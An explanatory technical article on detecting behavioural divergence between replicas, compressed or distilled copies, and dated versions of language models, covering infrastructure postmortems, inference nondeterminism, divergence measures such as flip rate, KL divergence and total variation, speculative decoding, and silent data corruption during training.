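# Detecting divergence between redundant copies and distilled versions of AI models

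## Which models are compared, and why copies come to differ

Organisations that deploy an AI model usually run copies of it on many machines, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, or train a smaller model to imitate it. They generally expect all these versions to behave alike. Detecting divergence means giving two of them the same input and checking whether their outputs differ. Any difference counts, whether or not it matters. Much divergence triggers no error message, and each output looks normal until someone compares it with the other.

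Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such episode. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for answers of the same quality from each. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults made some answers worse.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests over servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server,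 their follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the share stayed below 0.0004% of requests.

Deployments in late August introduced the other two faults. The first was a misconfiguration on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the words and word pieces a model builds text from) that rarely belong in the context. A Thai or Chinese word could appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The second arose when new code for choosing tokens triggered a dormant bug in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. This caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes drop the most probable one. Anthropic confirmed this fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other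 models. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to a small group) did not capture what users were reporting. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's frequent recovery from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the bad conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

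A benchmark average can reveal little about the routing error. Suppose a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). If 0.8% of the questions go to a bad server and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls by only 0.64 points. An evaluation that bypasses the production routing would miss the error entirely. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems from then on.

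Engineers can check a suspect server without a benchmark score by giving the same input to it and to a sound server, then comparing the outputs. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the compiler bug this way, using a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on CPUs.

### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of choosing it is

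$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates, appends it to the text and starts again.

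At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

Random drawing is an obstacle to comparison. Two perfectly identical models at temperature 1 will soon write different texts, and the difference says nothing about the models. Testers can decode greedily, give both models the same random seed, or compare the probabilities themselves in place of the tokens drawn from them. Outsiders can use the last option only where a provider returns log probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.)

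A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which should make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

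The cause is rounding. The computer adds the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together, so the rounding errors differ and the logits shift very slightly. So slight a shift can change which token ranks first only where the margin, the gap between the most likely and the second most likely token, is already small, as it probably was at token 103. Since every later token depends on the ones before it, one such change can alter the rest of the text. How much two finished texts differ is therefore a poor guide to how much the models that wrote them differ.

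### The pairs that people compare

Replicas are copies meant to run the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) at the same precision and with the same settings. In theory their outputs should be identical, but in practice a little noise makes them differ slightly. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had one party generate text and another recompute it with a trusted version of the model and the same random seed. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The trusted version is the reference, the model that the other is compared against. Some supposed replicas differ from the reference far more. *DiFR* cites tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, in which some outside vendors' versions of the model were only 61–72% similar to the reference on coarse statistics of how they called external tools. The two percentages measure different things,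 but rounding alone probably does not explain the vendors' figures.

A compressed copy is a model that has deliberately been made smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight to one of 16 levels. Pruning sets some weights to zero, commonly those already closest to it. Both methods change the logits on practically every input. The changes are usually small, so most of the chosen tokens stay the same, and those that differ are mostly ones where the top logits were already close. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of tokens match even when the provider's setup contained a minor misconfiguration. Honest replicas match on more than 98%, so a single answer is hardly enough to tell the two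 apart.

In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's full probabilities or only from text the teacher generated. It is usually smaller and may have a different internal structure, so its weights, unlike a quantized copy's, need not correspond one to one with the teacher's. Training makes the student more like the teacher on the training examples, but how far the similarity extends to other inputs has to be tested. The two models' probabilities can be expected to differ somewhat on nearly every input, so the tester has to decide how much difference to allow, and on which inputs.

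Redundant systems also provide pairs to compare. Fault-tolerant computers, including telephone exchanges, have long run duplicate components side by side. Each of these components is called a channel, and a comparator checks whether the channels' outputs match. Designers can make the channels replicas, or have them built separately, with different models or training data, in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. Separately built channels differ even when both are right. Two language models may word the same correct answer differently, so their comparator has to compare decisions rather than wording. With two channels, a mismatch shows that there is a problem but not which channel has it. Adding a third channel makes a majority vote possible.

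The last comparison is between the same model name at two dates. Providers often offer "pinned" versions, which imply that the model behind the name will stay the same, so its outputs at the two dates should differ only by noise. Chauvin and colleagues tested this by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints of 10 providers for more than four months and tracking the log probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights are public. No provider has confirmed any of these changes. Two of the providers they contacted did not answer, and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

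A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, recording that the provider had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

### Three causes of a mismatch

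The copies in these cases differ for three reasons. The first is a fault, which is something the operators did not intend, such as the misrouted requests or the lost top token. The second is benign noise, which is small numerical differences between correct runs of the same model, as in the Feynman experiment. The third is a real change of behaviour, in which someone has altered the model, its settings or its instructions, and the altered system works as built.

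A later episode at Anthropic shows how easily deliberate changes and bugs can be confused. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains that users had again complained of worse answers and traces the complaints to three product changes. Two had deliberate effects. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten waiting times, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which a broader set of tests later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The third change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. It was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made the model appear forgetful.

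The three changes looked to users like one broad, inconsistent decline, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The programming interface to the models was unaffected. Comparing the models alone at two dates would have shown no difference, because the changes were in the software around them.

A comparator receives only a pair of outputs, so it cannot tell why they differ. If the reference writes "Queens, New York" and the copy writes "New York City", the cause could be rounding, 4-bit weights, a faulty sampler or a new instruction in the prompt. Repeating the comparison many times helps separate noise, which has a typical size, from a lasting change, which shifts the average, but it still does not identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 method cannot tell an infrastructure change from a model update. They argue that providers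 should disclose both, because any systematic change in the outputs can spoil an experiment or an application. That is reasonable for a user who only wants to be alerted to a change, but an engineer who has to fix the problem also needs to know its cause.

Where to draw the line between noise and change is partly a choice. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision in two common software packages, and the gap between the packages was about as large as the gap caused by storing part of the model's working memory at reduced precision. They counted the reduced precision as a deviation, but they think users should decide whether to count the other package as one too.

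### Four views of how to compare

One way to handle this noise is to require replicas to match exactly. Thinking Machines showed that the variation in the Feynman completions disappears when the software always adds numbers in the same order, with all 1,000 completions coming out identical. Any mismatch between replicas then needs another explanation. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this can work across different chips and software. They prefer to measure the noise on runs they trust and flag only differences that exceed it.

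Designers of redundant systems worry instead that identical copies will share a fault and agree on a wrong answer, so they want the channels built differently. The fourth view concerns the choice of inputs. Two models may agree on a thousand ordinary prompts and differ on the next, so supporters of this view search for an input on which they differ, or try to prove that none exists. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues partly takes this approach by selecting prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, where a tiny change in the model shows in the output.

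The views differ on how much noise to tolerate and whether agreement is any evidence that an answer is right. They also differ on whether a student that matches its teacher in tests can replace it outside those tests, and on what a system should do when its copies disagree and nobody knows which one to trust.

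## Measuring how far two models differ

Suppose a model and its compressed copy each answer 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The copy may have given the same answers as the original, or it may have missed 50 questions that the original got right and correctly answered 50 that the original got wrong. In the second case, the scores are equal even though 10% of the questions have changed between right and wrong.

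Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that compressed neural networks diverge from the originals on a narrow subset of examples even when overall accuracy matches, as summarised in *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026). Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied the same effect in language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared 16-bit models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies made by six quantization schemes, on seven benchmarks. They called answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right "flips". Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but flips reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight, had a negligible number of flips.

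This count leaves out questions on which the two models gave different wrong answers. Including them would raise the number of changed answers by about a fifth on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by over two fifths on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

Gains and losses nearly balance, which is odd because a right answer can change to any of several wrong options, while a wrong answer has to change to the single correct one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between a model's two most probable options. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. As with single tokens, quantization mostly swaps options that were already close in probability. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, this model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

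Suppose the model had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It would lose 30 of them. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers would also change, and if between a third and a half of those became correct, it would gain 18 to 26 right answers. Accuracy would fall by roughly one point or less, while about 5% of the questions would flip between right and wrong.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, has the same weakness because it is also an average. A copy can assign higher probabilities than the original to some words and lower probabilities to others, yet have the same perplexity.

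Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose measuring correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. Two models that each score 60% can have a correctness agreement anywhere from 20% to 60%. They compressed four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits per weight. The highest agreement they found was 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on a school science test. They conclude that 31.8% of the decisions flipped, but that figure wrongly includes the questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so 12.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a total of 15.4%.

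Even 15.4% probably overstates the effect of quantization. For the smallest of the four models, perplexity on a Wikipedia text was 8.16 for the original, 10.23 for the 8-bit copy and 10.50 for one of the 4-bit copies. The other three models show a similar jump between the original and the 8-bit copy, which Rababah and colleagues do not explain. Since 8-bit copies are usually very close to their originals, the originals were probably scored with different software or settings. Unless testers run the reference and the copy in the same way, their results will include differences in set-up as well as the effect of compression.

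### Three measures on the same text

Testers can count right-wrong flips, where one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, only on questions with a known answer. On ordinary text, they compare the probabilities each model assigns to possible next tokens.

One changed token can alter everything after it, as in the Feynman experiment, so testers use teacher forcing to keep both models continuing the same text. The tester fixes a text in advance, often one that the reference model wrote, and at every position gives both models the text up to that point. Whatever token a model would have chosen, the next comparison still uses the fixed text.

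Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the reference gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ the probability that the copy gives it. Over a text of $T$ positions, the three usual measures are

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v p_t(v) \neq \arg\max_v q_t(v)\right]$$

$$\text{KL divergence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\right|$$

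The flip rate here is the share of positions at which the two models' top tokens differ. Measuring these top-token flips doesn't require a correct answer. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the reference model's probabilities to the copy's, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. It is measured in nats and has no upper limit. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe it as the smallest share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

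Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two positions in a text:

| | Reference | Copy | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | 0.07 | about 0.011 | changes |
| Position 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.83, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.07 | about 0.029 | stays the same |

At each position, the copy has moved 0.07 of the probability from the first token to the second. Total variation is half of 0.07 + 0.07 + 0, which is 0.07. KL divergence at the first position is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.43) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.47) + 0, or about 0.011. At the second position it is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.83) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.12) + 0, or about 0.029. It is larger at the second position because KL divergence depends on ratios, and the second token's probability has more than doubled there.

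Yet the top token changes only at the first position, where the KL divergence is smaller. The margin was 0.10 there and 0.85 at the second position. For the top token to change, the old top token has to lose probability and the new one has to gain it until the gap closes. Neither token's probability can change by more than the total variation, so the total variation must be at least half the margin. This minimum is 0.425 at the second position and 0.05 at the first, where the total variation of 0.07 exceeds it.

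These measures can be compared only when they refer to the same decision. Qamar and colleagues report a 4-bit copy of the model Teuken-7B whose accuracy on a test of everyday physics fell by only 0.2 points, with 4.84% right-wrong flips and a total variation of 0.560. The flips depend on which of the offered answers the model preferred, whereas the total variation covers every token that could have come next after the prompt. Much of the total variation may therefore come from probability moving between ways of starting a sentence. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can lower the total variation but never raise it.

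### How many tokens change

Published reports on compressed models usually give an average KL divergence, but an engineer choosing between two copies would often rather know how many tokens each one changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures how the two quantities are related in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

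The copies came from nine kinds of alteration, including rounding the weights to between 8 and 3 bits, several forms of pruning, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. For most of the tests, the unaltered model wrote a text by greedy decoding in response to maths problems, exam questions or encyclopedia extracts. One set of tests instead used the actual continuation of Wikipedia articles. Felicio then scored every copy on the same text by teacher forcing.

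Top-token flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05, with 95% of values between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.03 therefore changes the top token at roughly 3 positions in 100. This holds only as an average over many positions. The two positions in the table had the same total variation, but the top token changed at only one of them.

A case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio might be close to one. Let the margin $g$ now be the difference between their logits, and suppose margins of all relevant sizes are equally common, with a share $\rho$ of positions per unit of margin. Compression shifts each margin by a small amount $\epsilon$, up or down with equal chance. The top token changes only where the margin was smaller than $\epsilon$ and the shift was downward, so the flip rate is about $\rho\epsilon/2$.

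The same shift moves some probability at every position. With $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ as the leading token's probability, the amount is about $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)\epsilon$. Adding this up over all margins gives the average total variation:

$$\rho\epsilon\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \frac{\rho\epsilon}{2}$$

The two results are equal. In real text, unlike in this case, small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation without changing which token is most likely. Felicio found that these two effects nearly cancel.

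The argument also depends on compression pushing margins down about as often as up. A median of 50.4% of the measured shifts at small margins were downward. A simulation that added random noise with no preferred direction to the original model's logits predicted the ratio with an average error of about 4%. But the ratio is not guaranteed to be near one. The strict limit from the half-margin rule would allow several times as many top-token flips as compressed models produce.

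KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. At position 1 of the table, moving 0.01 of the probability from the first token to the second gives a KL divergence of about 0.00022. Moving 0.02 gives about 0.00089, four times as much, although total variation only doubles. The number of top-token flips grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so it grows with the square root of KL divergence.

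Felicio shows this effect in versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained to withstand 4-bit rounding. The rounding caused only 29–57% as much KL divergence in these versions as in the ordinary models. Top-token flips fell much less, to 55–77% of the ordinary models' level, which is close to what the square root predicts. A reader who saw only the KL divergence would overestimate how many changed tokens the training had prevented.

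This is easy to allow for within one model and one kind of text. Comparing different texts is harder, because the reported KL divergence has already been averaged over all positions before anyone takes a square root. For example, two texts of 100 positions could each have an average KL divergence of 0.01. In the first, every position has a value of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. In the second, four positions have a value of 0.25 and the rest have zero, so the square root is 0.5 at four positions and averages 0.02 over the text. If flips are proportional to the square root at each position, the first text has five times as many flips as the second, even though the reported KL divergence is the same.

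In practice, too, when a model solves school maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, uncertainty is spread more evenly. Across Felicio's combinations of model and text, the number of top-token flips for a given square root of KL divergence varied about fourfold. At a KL divergence of 0.01, flips ranged from about 1.3% to about 5.7% of tokens.

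This can put two compression methods in the wrong order. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the lower KL divergence also changed fewer top tokens. The order was wrong in 0.2% of pairs when both copies came from the same model and were scored on the same text, and in 10.8% when the models and texts differed. For total variation, the figures were 0.0% and 1.3%. KL divergence is therefore adequate for ranking methods within one report, but total variation is better for comparing methods across reports. Counting the flips directly is better still for anyone who can run both models on the task, and it takes no more work.

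Tied logits can distort even a simple count of flips. Models that run in a common 16-bit format produce coarsely rounded logits, so the two highest can be exactly equal. In these experiments, that happened at a median of 1.16% of positions. The winner of a tie is arbitrary, and when the copy is very close to the original, ties account for most of the apparent flips. Felicio removed the ties by computing the final layer at 32 bits.

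### Where the rule fails

In the hardest test, Felicio made predictions before scoring eight of the models on short Python programs. The ratio of top-token flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, well inside the wide range predicted. Three predictions about KL divergence failed for at least half of the models. Different compression methods no longer shared a common scale, even for one model on one text. Copies pruned with SparseGPT typically had 21% more flips than expected from their KL divergence.

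A second test used three models from outside the original study, again with predictions fixed in advance, and included copies running on real low-precision software. This time the ratio on code fell below the predicted minimum of 0.99 for two models, Granite (0.987) and Mistral-Nemo (0.91). Granite's shortfall is trivial, but Mistral-Nemo's means that total variation overstated the number of changed tokens by about 10%. When Felicio used one kind of text to predict the flips on another, total variation was still much more accurate than KL divergence for all three models, with median errors of 10–16% against 34–53%.

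Khan and Tiwari tested the rule on a very different model, Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that reads a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability. When they rounded its weights, they found 0.92 changed decisions per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's figure. When they deleted layers, total variation no longer tracked the changes. On questions unlike Laya's training data, they had predicted a ratio below 0.6 but found 1.75, so total variation badly underestimated how many decisions changed. Layer removal also differed from the other methods in Felicio's results, though by only about 5%. The rule is probably safe for modest rounding of a language model's weights. Felicio did not test distillation or fine-tuning, and the differences between a teacher and a student that learned its weights separately may not resemble the effects of random noise.

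None of the three measures shows how much a changed token matters or whether it is an error. Felicio compared two pruned copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 on maths problems and nearly the same share of top-token flips, but one had lost 33.3 points of accuracy on those problems and the other had gained 4.8.

### A comparison built into text generation

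Speculative decoding continually compares two models to generate text faster. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and a large target model checks them by computing its own probabilities for all of them in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. At each position, both models predict from the same preceding text, much as in teacher forcing.

When the system samples at random, it draws a token $v$ from the draft model's probabilities $q$ and accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ holds the target's probabilities. If the target finds the token at least as likely as the draft model does, the system always accepts it. After a rejection it draws a replacement in a way that keeps the final text true to the target's probabilities. The overall chance of acceptance at one position is

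$$\sum_v q(v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right) = \sum_v \min\bigl(p(v),q(v)\bigr) = 1-\text{total variation}$$

With the reference in the table as the target and the copy as the draft, the first position gives 0.43 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.93. The second also gives 0.83 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.93. Under greedy decoding, the system accepts a draft token only if it is the target's top token, so it would reject the draft token at the first position and accept the one at the second.

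In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) use the same quantity, which they call the expected acceptance rate, to judge compressed copies, even when the copies aren't used as drafts. A rate of 0.99 means that the two models would produce the same token 99% of the time if their random draws were matched as well as possible.

Matching the random draws matters because, with separate draws, the reference and the copy at position 1 would agree 41% of the time, and two runs of the reference itself would agree 42% of the time. A tester who compared the sampled tokens would hardly notice that the copy was different.

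Helcig and colleagues also found that they could keep benchmark accuracy within its normal random variation at as few as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model, but needed 5 to 6 bits to reach an expected acceptance rate of 0.99. A copy can therefore match the original's benchmark accuracy to within that variation while its probabilities still differ measurably from the original's.

Felicio tested whether total variation, measured beforehand by teacher forcing, predicts how many draft tokens a working system accepts. The draft was a compressed copy of the target in 23 of the 43 pairs and a smaller model from the same family, sometimes also compressed, in the other 20. Total variation predicted the rate of top-token flips with an average error of 4.3% for the compressed copies and 3.6% for the smaller models. This suggests that the near-one ratio is not confined to compressed copies,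 though all the drafts shared their target's vocabulary and all the prompts were maths problems.

In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, predictions of greedy acceptance from total variation were off by an average of 1.1–2.4% on maths and code. Predictions from KL divergence, using a conversion factor from earlier tests, were off by 2.5–5.1% on maths and 18–22% on code. Both methods somewhat overestimated acceptance in the pairs tested, because disagreements tend to cluster.

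An operator who already uses speculative decoding can measure divergence with almost no extra computation. If the acceptance rate drops while users' requests stay much the same, the two models have probably become less alike, though the operator cannot tell from the rate alone which one has changed.

### The choice of test inputs

All of these figures depend on the text or questions the tester chose. Dutta and colleagues found fewer right-wrong flips on easier tasks. One 4-bit scheme flipped 3–6% of the answers on the everyday-physics test and 8–16% on the harder MMLU. The gap between two tests can be larger when one of them resembles the training data. Khan and Tiwari report that rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits in small groups changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions of the kind it was trained on, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Removing six layers changed 0.9% and 9.1%,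 respectively.

Margins, the gaps between a model's top answer and its runner-up, probably explain part of this. A model is likely to have wide margins on familiar questions, so a small disturbance doesn't change those answers. A tester who wants to catch even a tiny change can choose inputs where the top two answers are nearly tied, but one who wants to know what users will experience needs inputs like theirs.

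Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, applies this reasoning to safety tests. Ferrara hypothesizes that training a model directly to refuse harmful requests gives it wide margins on those requests. Developers seldom train a model directly to avoid volunteering a stereotype in a long answer, so its margins there may be narrow, and compression could change its behavior.

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) compares copies of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, quantized to as little as about one bit per weight. At every level of quantization, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and scored about 97% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias. Ferrara also gave the copies open-ended requests in eight languages, such as one from a landlord asking about late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged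 whether each answer contained a stereotype. It found one in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at about 2 bits and 26.6% at about one bit.

The result is good evidence that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss stereotypes in longer answers. It is much weaker evidence of divergence, because all three rates come from compressed copies. To show that compression caused the stereotypes, a tester would need the full-precision model's rate on the same prompts with the same judge. If that rate were also about 24%, which is quite possible, the 4-bit copy would be reproducing a fault of the original. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of 23 models in ten languages, notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ and warns that models with such scores may still express biases in open-ended text.

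The three rates are also nearly flat, so they are not evidence that bias rises with compression. The rate did rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%, under a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, but that judge's rates were far lower throughout. Ferrara calls the increase provisional. Results from a separate set of prompts support it more strongly. Under the independent judge, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% for the 4-bit copy to 23.0% for the 2-bit copy, and it also rose under the smaller judge. But a screen of five model families found no difference between 8-bit and 2-bit copies larger than the statistical uncertainty.

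Teacher forcing would not fully settle the matter, because if the fixed text is an unbiased answer from the original model, the test never covers the sentences the copy would have written after departing from that answer. The tester has to let both models write their own answers to the same prompts and have the same judge score them without knowing which model wrote which. Ferrara estimates that detecting a change of the size observed within one model family would take several hundred to more than a thousand prompts at each level of compression.

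## The case for exact matching between identical copies

A tester who compares a model with its compressed copy has to choose a measure and decide how large a difference to accept. Some engineers who compare replicas avoid both decisions by making the software deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output bit for bit, and treating any differing bit as a fault. They consider a threshold a weakness because a fault below it goes unnoticed.

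Exact matching comes from fault-tolerant computers. In a lockstep system, two processors start from the same state, receive the same input and carry out the same operations, and a comparator checks their outputs after each step. Engineers call this arrangement dual modular redundancy. Some designs run one processor slightly behind the other, so that a voltage spike or a burst of radiation hits the two at different points in the calculation and is unlikely to corrupt both in the same way. The comparator doesn't have to allow for small differences, because two working processors that execute the same instructions on the same numbers get exactly the same result.

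### Processors that miscalculate

Processors occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was seeing a few unreliable cores (the calculating units on a chip) per several thousand machines. Manufacturing tests had missed the defects.

A rate of a few per several thousand is enough to matter when a company trains one model on thousands of processors for weeks. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that such corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in training Llama 3. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) counts 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs, though this category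 also includes other numerical failures. All these figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

The engineers on the 32,000-GPU job looked for faulty servers by deterministic replay, running the same short piece of training on one server at a time with the same data and saved starting state. They switched off some speed optimisations and forced the software to use repeatable algorithms, so that healthy servers would finish with identical results. A server with a different result is therefore suspect, even if its training never crashed.

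In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to study the effects of these errors. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 servers that had failed its tests, and they paired each with a healthy server. The two servers in each pair trained the same model on the same data with deterministic software. All the healthy servers gave identical results for the same computation, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

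One experiment compared each faulty server with a healthy one after every block of the network, then overwrote the faulty server's numbers with the healthy server's so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 faulty servers made no errors. On the worst server, about 29 in every 1,000 numbers output by the attention blocks were wrong. On three others, only a few per billion were wrong.

Another experiment let the errors accumulate while training a model from scratch. The loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, was practically the same on healthy and faulty servers, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty server matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

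Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on question-answering tasks. On the CosmosQA reading test, the healthy server's model scored 90.79%. Most of the faulty servers' models scored within a point of that, though several of them gave different answers from it on about 5% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed more answers (6.7%). But one faulty server's model scored zero, because its loss had jumped near the end of training.

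The server that produced the ruined model had only about two wrong numbers per billion in its attention outputs in the block-by-block test. The server with 29 per 1,000 produced a model that scored 90.61%. The size of the mismatch was therefore a poor guide to the damage, which is a good reason to investigate every mismatch, however small. One ruined model is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

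A server can pass an exact comparison and still fail under a full workload. Comparing after every block left the processors idle part of the time, which changed how often they failed. One server that miscalculated at every step under a lighter check rarely did so under the block-by-block check.

### Checking a training run as it goes

Full duplication would double the computing needed for training. Checksums on the matrix multiplications need much less, but they did not detect the errors reliably when Ma and colleagues tried them. Large training jobs already run many replicas, each of which computes a gradient (a proposed change to the weights) from its own share of the data before the system averages the gradients. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a single "shadow" replica that would repeat the work of one replica at each step, so that the system could compare the two gradients. In a job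 with 64 replicas, this would add about 1.6% to the computing. If the shadow checked the replicas in turn, it would check each one only once every 64 steps and could miss a fault that comes and goes.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, compares weights. Every replica applies the same averaged update, so their weights should always be identical. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the training system periodically computes a hash of each replica's weights and requires all the hashes to match. A hash is a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the weights does. The check is mainly meant to catch errors in the arithmetic circuits, which lack the error-correcting codes that protect memory. In one run, Poolside's engineers traced extremely large gradients to a single machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier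 runs.

The hashes also exposed software bugs. Some steps of the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, were not repeatable until the engineers fixed the algorithms it used. In another case, the code that saves and restores training had left one replica with certain settings stored at 64 bits while the others used 32. Poolside expects that such bugs would otherwise have caused slow drift that was hard to trace.

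Comparing hashes of the weights cannot catch every hardware error. If one replica computes a wrong gradient, the error enters the average and reaches every replica in the same form, so the hashes still match. The comparison covers only the work that all replicas repeat. The shadow replica would cover the gradients, which each replica computes from different data.

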